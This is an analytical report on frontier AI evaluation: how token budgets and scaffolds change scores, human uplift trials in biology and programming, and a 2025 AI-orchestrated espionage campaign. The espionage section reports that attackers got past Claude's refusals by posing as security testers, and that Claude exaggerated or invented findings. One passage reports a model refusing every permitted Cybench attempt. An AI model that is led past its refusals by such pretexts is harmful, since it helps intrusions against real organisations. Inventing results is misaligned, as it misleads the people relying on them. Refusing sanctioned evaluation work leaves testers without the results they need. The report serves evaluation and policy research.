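In the paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's success rate against the cost of the tokens it used. All the models did better with larger budgets, but most levelled off far below their limits. The plot did not include o3 or o4-mini, the newest OpenAI models in the paper.

METR found something similar in June 2025, when it tested six open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. It allowed DeepSeek's two reasoning models 8 million tokens per run and the other four models 2 million. It then calculated each model's time horizon at smaller budgets, counting unfinished runs as failures. Based on this preliminary analysis, METR expected that five of the six would not benefit substantially from more tokens. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which METR had trouble running with a larger budget because its connection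 to the model was unreliable.

These results show that METR's setups gained little from more tokens, but another setup might have used them better. METR spent only about one working day eliciting each of the six open models. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledged that their scaffolds made fairly limited use of inference compute. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have, so there was plenty of room to spend more.

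In a 2025 online discussion, a METR staff member said the organisation had originally chosen a limit of 2 million tokens because it considered that high enough not to hold models back. The staff member thought the limit was possibly outdated by then, but did not expect a larger one to make a meaningful difference.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer plateau in tests run by government bodies from several countries in January 2026. For the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, identified only as Model E and Model F, on 40 professional-level challenges from the benchmark Cybench and 79 easier tasks from another, Intercode. The models had ten attempts at each task with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the testers also ran a version with 5 million.

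A model can keep running out of tokens even when the limit is not why it fails. Model E used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the budget hardly changed its success rate of about 10%. Seah and colleagues concluded that the model solved problems inefficiently and may have been using its tokens without making progress.

Model F usually stopped long before it ran out of tokens, and reached the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts. The exercise has no results for Model F on Cybench with 5 million tokens. Seah and colleagues found that both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens on both benchmarks.

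Doubling a budget is a fairly weak test. Even a model that gained 10 points per tenfold increase would gain only 3 from one doubling, and with 400 attempts at each budget, chance could hide an effect of that size. The early levelling-off is stronger evidence, because it covers a much wider range of budgets.

### Newer models or a different protocol

The January exercise and UK AISI's study seem to disagree about hacking. The simplest explanation is that newer and stronger models make better use of extra tokens. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested several such models on 39 Cybench challenges. They allowed most models $2.10 per attempt, then calculated how many attempts would have succeeded with a limit of $0.80:

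| Model | $0.80 limit | Full budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 points |

All three did far better on Cybench than Models E and F. Two of them gained substantially from a budget less than three times as large. GPT-5.5 gained little because it had already solved most of the challenges for under $0.80.

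However, these limits were in dollars, and a dollar buys more work from some models than from others. Opus 4.8 cost about 12 times as much per tool call as DeepSeek v4 Flash, based on the totals Kassianik and colleagues report. The $0.80 limit therefore stopped Opus after far fewer steps, and part of its 19-point gain probably reflects a tight starting budget. The models may also have remembered solutions to some of the challenges, which have been public since 2024. The researchers reported checking for this only on their other benchmark.

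Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench attempt before using a single tool, so it would have scored zero with any token budget.

UK AISI's study gives better evidence about newer models because it ran successive versions in the same loop. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while those of later models generally kept rising. On the capture-the-flag challenges, the newer model gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens in roughly 97% of pairs. But on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, the rate of gain had little relation to a model's release date.

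UK AISI also looked at individual tasks and found that newer models solved harder ones and, on most benchmarks, were more consistent. They did not always need fewer tokens per solution. This suggests that a fixed token budget may understate newer models' capabilities more than older models', because some of the tasks newer models can now solve require long runs.

Differences in protocol probably matter too. In METR's early-2025 scaffolds, a run ended when the model submitted its answer, so a model that submitted too soon left some of its budget unused. Kwa and colleagues found that o1 often did this. UK AISI's software instead prompted the model to reconsider after every answer. On TerminalBench, the share of successful runs rose by about 10 percentage points between the first answer and the best one. METR's plateaus may therefore partly reflect models stopping early rather than a limit on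 what they could do with more tokens.

The benefit of a larger budget also depends on the type of task, even when the model and the loop stay the same. Kassianik and colleagues also gave their models 31 questions about past cyberattacks to answer by searching a company's security records. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The researchers found that the extra money often went on more searches after a model had missed the key evidence. The scores are not very reliable, since Opus 4.8 earned half the points without access to the records, probably because it had memorized some of the answers.

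Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as a plateau. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly beyond 5 million tokens on its software tasks. UK AISI found that a closely related model, GPT-5.1 Codex, was still improving on hacking challenges at 50 million tokens. Both findings could describe the same curve, because a modest gain can exceed 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens.

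The plot by Kwa and colleagues and UK AISI's study have no models in common, so these results cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the protocol. Running o1 with UK AISI's budgets and repeated submissions would help to do so. It would also test the late-2024 fear directly, which none of these studies of newer models can do.

### From test budgets to real use

UK AISI's gains do not measure the gap, because its "typical budgets" describe common practice on public benchmarks. The gap depends on the budget behind a particular score in a system card, but 42 of the 61 sources UK AISI collected gave no token limit. Those 42 include OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and UK AISI's own 2024 web page about its tests of o1.

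UK AISI took the starting scores from its own runs, cut off at the typical budget, rather than from published results. It used samples of up to 100 tasks per benchmark. Its runs already allowed repeated answers, which most published tests did not. Adding 12 points to a developer's score on Humanity's Last Exam would therefore not reliably estimate what users could achieve.

Users also rarely have a judge that confirms answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain over the typical budget was 15.5 points when the software told the model whether its answers were right, and 8.3 points without that feedback. Even the lower figure is generous, because UK AISI counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, whether or not a user could have told which one.

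UK AISI rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a right answer kept it. In a small pilot, having another AI model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so a user without a perfect judge could still get part of the benefit.

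Hacking comes closest to the study's conditions because an attacker who has stolen the data knows the attack worked. The budgets are also affordable, as UK AISI's survey lists cost limits of about $60 for the capture-the-flag tests and $80 for The Last Ones. A pre-deployment evaluation that stopped at a few million tokens could therefore miss attacks that a determined user could pay for, although the study does not report how many points it would miss.

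None of these studies varied the token budget on tasks related to biological weapons, where answers are much harder to check.

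## Whether higher scores meant more real-world help

Compute tiers, scaffolds and token budgets change what a model can do on its own. Many of the risks in system cards depend more on uplift, the improvement in what people can do with the model's help.

Companies had published very few uplift trials by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers as of July that year and lists only one trial, by Anthropic. OpenAI described a trial with novices in its system card for ChatGPT agent the same month.

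A model with a higher benchmark score may not help a novice more, since the novice still has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the advice. The same model can also become more helpful as people learn to use it.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether they helped people plan a biological attack. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The others also had Claude with its safeguards removed and could use its extended thinking mode and Research tool. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

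| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that plans from the groups with Claude contained substantially fewer critical failures, though every participant's plan still had some.

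Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to that threshold to rule out dangerous uplift, and released the model with stronger safeguards.

The caution was sensible, because the ratio depends heavily on a small comparison group. If the internet-only group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have been 3.15. No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5 in this trial, because with the comparison group at 25%, even a perfect plan would have produced a ratio of 4.

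This study is still the closest thing to a proper baseline for uplift, because it took place before release and gave people tools that customers would also have. However, the tested versions differed slightly from the released ones. The Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic thought was probably less capable. On one virology task that the models did alone, the final versions scored higher than the safeguard-free versions Anthropic had tested.

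The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar result for non-experts who wrote protocols, or laboratory instructions, for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with frontier models as for those with only the internet (2.8 to 7.9, presumably a 95% interval).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds is not 4.7 times the chance. If a fraction p₀ of the internet group succeeds and the odds ratio is r, the fraction of the AI group that succeeds is

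p₁ = r · p₀ / (1 − p₀ + r · p₀)

An odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a success rate of 20% to 54%, which is 2.7 times as high, but it would raise a rate of 50% to 82%, which is only 1.6 times as high. The difference between UK AISI's 4.7 and Anthropic's 2.53 is therefore poor evidence that models had become more helpful.

### Novices in the laboratory

Someone who writes a good plan may not be able to carry it out, because laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, the skills and tricks that people usually learn by doing or from a colleague.

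Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic tasks, and found no evidence that Claude helped. Both groups did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement, and with eight people, the trial could detect only a huge effect.

UK AISI's report is more positive. In its own laboratory work, novices with a language model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. But the report gives no sample size, model name or success rate for a comparison group, so readers can't work out how much the model helped. The link between heavier use and success is also hard to interpret, because people who are making progress may have more to ask about.

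The best laboratory evidence comes from a much larger trial, run in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025 and funded by Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one group, of 77 people, could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

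The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. Given how hard the tasks turned out to be, the researchers calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

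The other results lean towards a modest benefit:

- People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of statistical significance.
- They also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.
- When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
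- A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. Its interval includes the possibility of no effect, but it makes a fivefold benefit on a typical task look very unlikely for these models and users.

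How people used the models partly explains the disappointing results. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret images and much of the work involves judging what something looks like. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not easily tell. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models helped, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

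Better use of the models might have produced more uplift, but there was no direct evidence of this in the trial. In the cell task, the people who used AI most did no better than the rest, unlike in UK AISI's studies. Volunteers had four hours of training in using language models, and Hong and colleagues accept that novices with more practice using them might have got more help. They also warn against treating their result as a worst case, because nobody had built tools around the models for this work. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some tasks.

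### Novices at a computer

The effect was much larger on biology tasks that people can finish at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and design problems from eight benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could call Google's Deep Research agent once an hour.

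AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts using the internet had scored 22%.

Most of these novices still did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, experts 33% and the best model alone 49%. About half of the participants with AI said they were unsure when comparing answers from different models, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that poor judgement about when to rely on the models may partly explain the shortfall. In this case, a system card that reports only the model's own score would overstate how much a novice gets from the model, even if the developer elicited the model poorly.

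Humanity's Last Exam seemed to be an exception, because novices with AI scored 28% while the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants found the exam's questions posted online, so contamination may explain some of the difference.

The trial has other weaknesses. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and 47 others did the programming problems. On the one benchmark where AI made no clear difference, the researchers had given the volunteers the most important research paper, which probably removed much of what a model could have added. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

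In Zhang's trial, the participants with AI used models with their safeguards on, so in that respect the trial is closer to real use than Anthropic's or Hong's. Nearly 90% of these participants gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards.

Both 2026 trials used models from about the same period, so their results differ mostly because of the tasks. A novice working at a computer can often hand in what the model wrote, while a novice at the lab bench has to carry out the model's advice by hand and may not discover a mistake for days. The same improvement in a model's score could therefore help one user a great deal and another very little.

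### Experienced programmers

Models should be more useful in software, since programs are easy to test and AI developers train models heavily on programming. With a good scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could fix more than 60% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified. But *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that this model and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, slowed experienced programmers down.

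Becker and colleagues, who work at METR, recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. Each had worked on their project for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most of them used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers measured

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

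The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

A benchmark bug comes with a clear description and automatic tests. These developers had to satisfy human reviewers in projects that averaged more than a million lines of code. They also knew the code very well already, which left a model less to contribute. The result may not apply to beginners or new projects. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and Becker and colleagues thought better prompts or a better scaffold might have turned the slowdown into a speedup.

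Developers' mistaken beliefs about their own speed also matter for pre-release testing. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, the closest thing to an estimate of programming uplift is a survey of four of the company's own researchers. They reported some productivity gains, and none thought the model could replace a junior colleague. One of Anthropic's criteria for ruling out a dangerous level of autonomy was a median estimated productivity boost below threefold. If METR's developers could not tell whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, such a survey is a weak test.

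METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the new estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One never finished any of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

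A hypothetical example shows how much this kind of selection can lower the measured time saving. Suppose all of a developer's tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for 30% of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial's measured saving will be about 9%, and if the developer withholds all of them, it will be zero.

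Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes, because a developer may start an agent on one task and do something else while it runs.

A reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated an overall speedup of about 6%, or about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. The adjustment deliberately used assumptions that favour a large speedup. In its own *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this trial design had become unreliable.

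Self-reported gains are higher still. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI tripled their speed, while median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Tripled speed would mean taking 67% less time, a far larger saving than even the favourable end of the interval for returning developers. The respondents were different people using later tools, so part of that difference could be real. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

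The two trials show how quickly a measurement of uplift can go out of date. In less than a year, the returning developers went from losing time to probably saving it. But by then they had newer models, better agents and more practice, and METR cannot say how much each contributed. Only the better agents and the practice could have made an already released model more useful.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

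In cybersecurity, the main evidence about real use is an attack described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

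The attackers built their own scaffold around Claude Code. It divided an attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, which searched for weaknesses, broke in and sorted through stolen data. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by posing as security companies testing their clients' defences. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

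Anthropic does not name the model version, so it is hard to know which system card to compare with the result. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were already on sale, and Anthropic concluded in their shared card that neither showed catastrophically risky hacking abilities. Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August. Mowshowitz notes in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that Anthropic considered it not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, so the company's rules did not require a full set of new tests.

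Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after detecting the attack, although the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* is sometimes contrasted with the campaign. The card describes the model as very unlikely to enable catastrophic cyber operations, and expert testers thought it could not carry out mostly autonomous or advanced cyber operations.

Whether the campaign contradicts these conclusions depends on what "catastrophic" and "mostly autonomous" mean. Stealing data from a few organisations is serious but falls well short of the catastrophes Anthropic had in mind. Claude did most of the hands-on work, but people made the important decisions. The attackers relied mainly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, so the model could help them without inventing new attacks.

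Anthropic had described a similar danger in May. In one scenario in the Opus 4 card, a skilled group ran many more operations at once, possibly with a scaffold designed by experts. Anthropic tested Opus 4 with such a scaffold on three practice networks of 25 to 50 computers, where it generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without that scaffold, Opus 4 broke into two of four smaller networks, each counted as a success if at least one of 30 attempts worked. Anthropic had therefore tried the right kind of setup, but its tests could not show how much a well-funded group would achieve with months to improve its own version.

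In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic said that larger token budgets, better scaffolds and repeated attempts might already add up to a "sizable overhang" in hacking tests. UK AISI's experience supports this, since two weeks of work on a scaffold raised one model's score on the institute's hacking tasks by nearly 10 points. But models working alone still struggled on its practice networks and rarely completed the second or third stage of an attack. In the real attacks, people chose the targets and approved each stage, which may have helped the attackers get past problems like these.

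The 80–90% figure measures Claude's share of the work, not uplift, which is how much more the attackers achieved than they would have without Claude. Anthropic had no way to observe uplift. If Claude did 80% of the work and all of it was useful, the group got five times as much done as it would have by hand. If half of Claude's work was worthless, it got three times as much done. Anthropic reports that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers also had to spend time checking. A state-sponsored group is unlikely to have done everything by hand without Claude, since hackers have long used automated tools.

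One incident is an existence proof, in Chan's sense. It shows that a released model in a custom scaffold could do most of the hands-on work in real intrusions against important targets. It cannot show how often such attacks succeed or how many groups could repeat this one, and Anthropic would not see attacks that used another company's model. It also does not show that the pre-release tests scored the model too low, because nobody ran the same task before release.

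In its summary of the report, Anthropic wrote that its tests had shown hacking abilities doubling in six months. It had predicted that these abilities would keep evolving, but was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale.

### The missing comparisons

Finding out whether people got more help than a developer had estimated would require measuring uplift on the same task twice, once before release and once with the system as people later used it. None of these studies includes both measurements.

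| Study | Earlier estimate of the same quantity | Tools | Age of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, attack planning | This was the pre-release estimate | Extended thinking and Research | Unreleased |
| UK AISI, written protocols | None given | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | Only a tiny pilot on easier tasks | Chat models, no special scaffold | Leading models about one to four months at the start |
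| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | Scores for models alone | Chat models and Deep Research | New to a few months |
| Becker and colleagues, programming | None given | Mostly Cursor | New to about a year |
| METR, second programming trial | The first trial, with older models | Various, including Claude Code and Codex | Latest available |
| Anthropic, espionage | Scores on practice networks | Custom scaffold around Claude Code | Not stated |

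None of these trials has separate results for o1, the model the dispute began with, or for a high-compute tier such as o3-pro. The attackers used the strongest scaffold, but there was no comparison group for them. Most of the models in the trials were months old, so the results can't show what people learn to do with a model over a year or two.

Anthropic's planning trial would be the easiest to extend, since it already has a task and a marking scheme. Let A be the average result with AI and C the result without it, with 1 standing for the trial before release and 2 for the later one. The gap in uplift is then

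(A₂ − C₂) − (A₁ − C₁)

Each of the four averages adds error. If each group had 76 people, as Hong's internet group did, and about half of them succeeded at the task, the margin of error on the gap would be about 22 percentage points. It would be better to run a single trial that randomly gives volunteers either the setup the developer tested or the one people now use. That comparison wouldn't need the groups without AI, so the margin would fall to about 16 points.

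High-compute tiers that seemed to run the same underlying model mostly added 3 to 8 points to benchmark scores. A trial would need more than 600 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point change in people's success rate.
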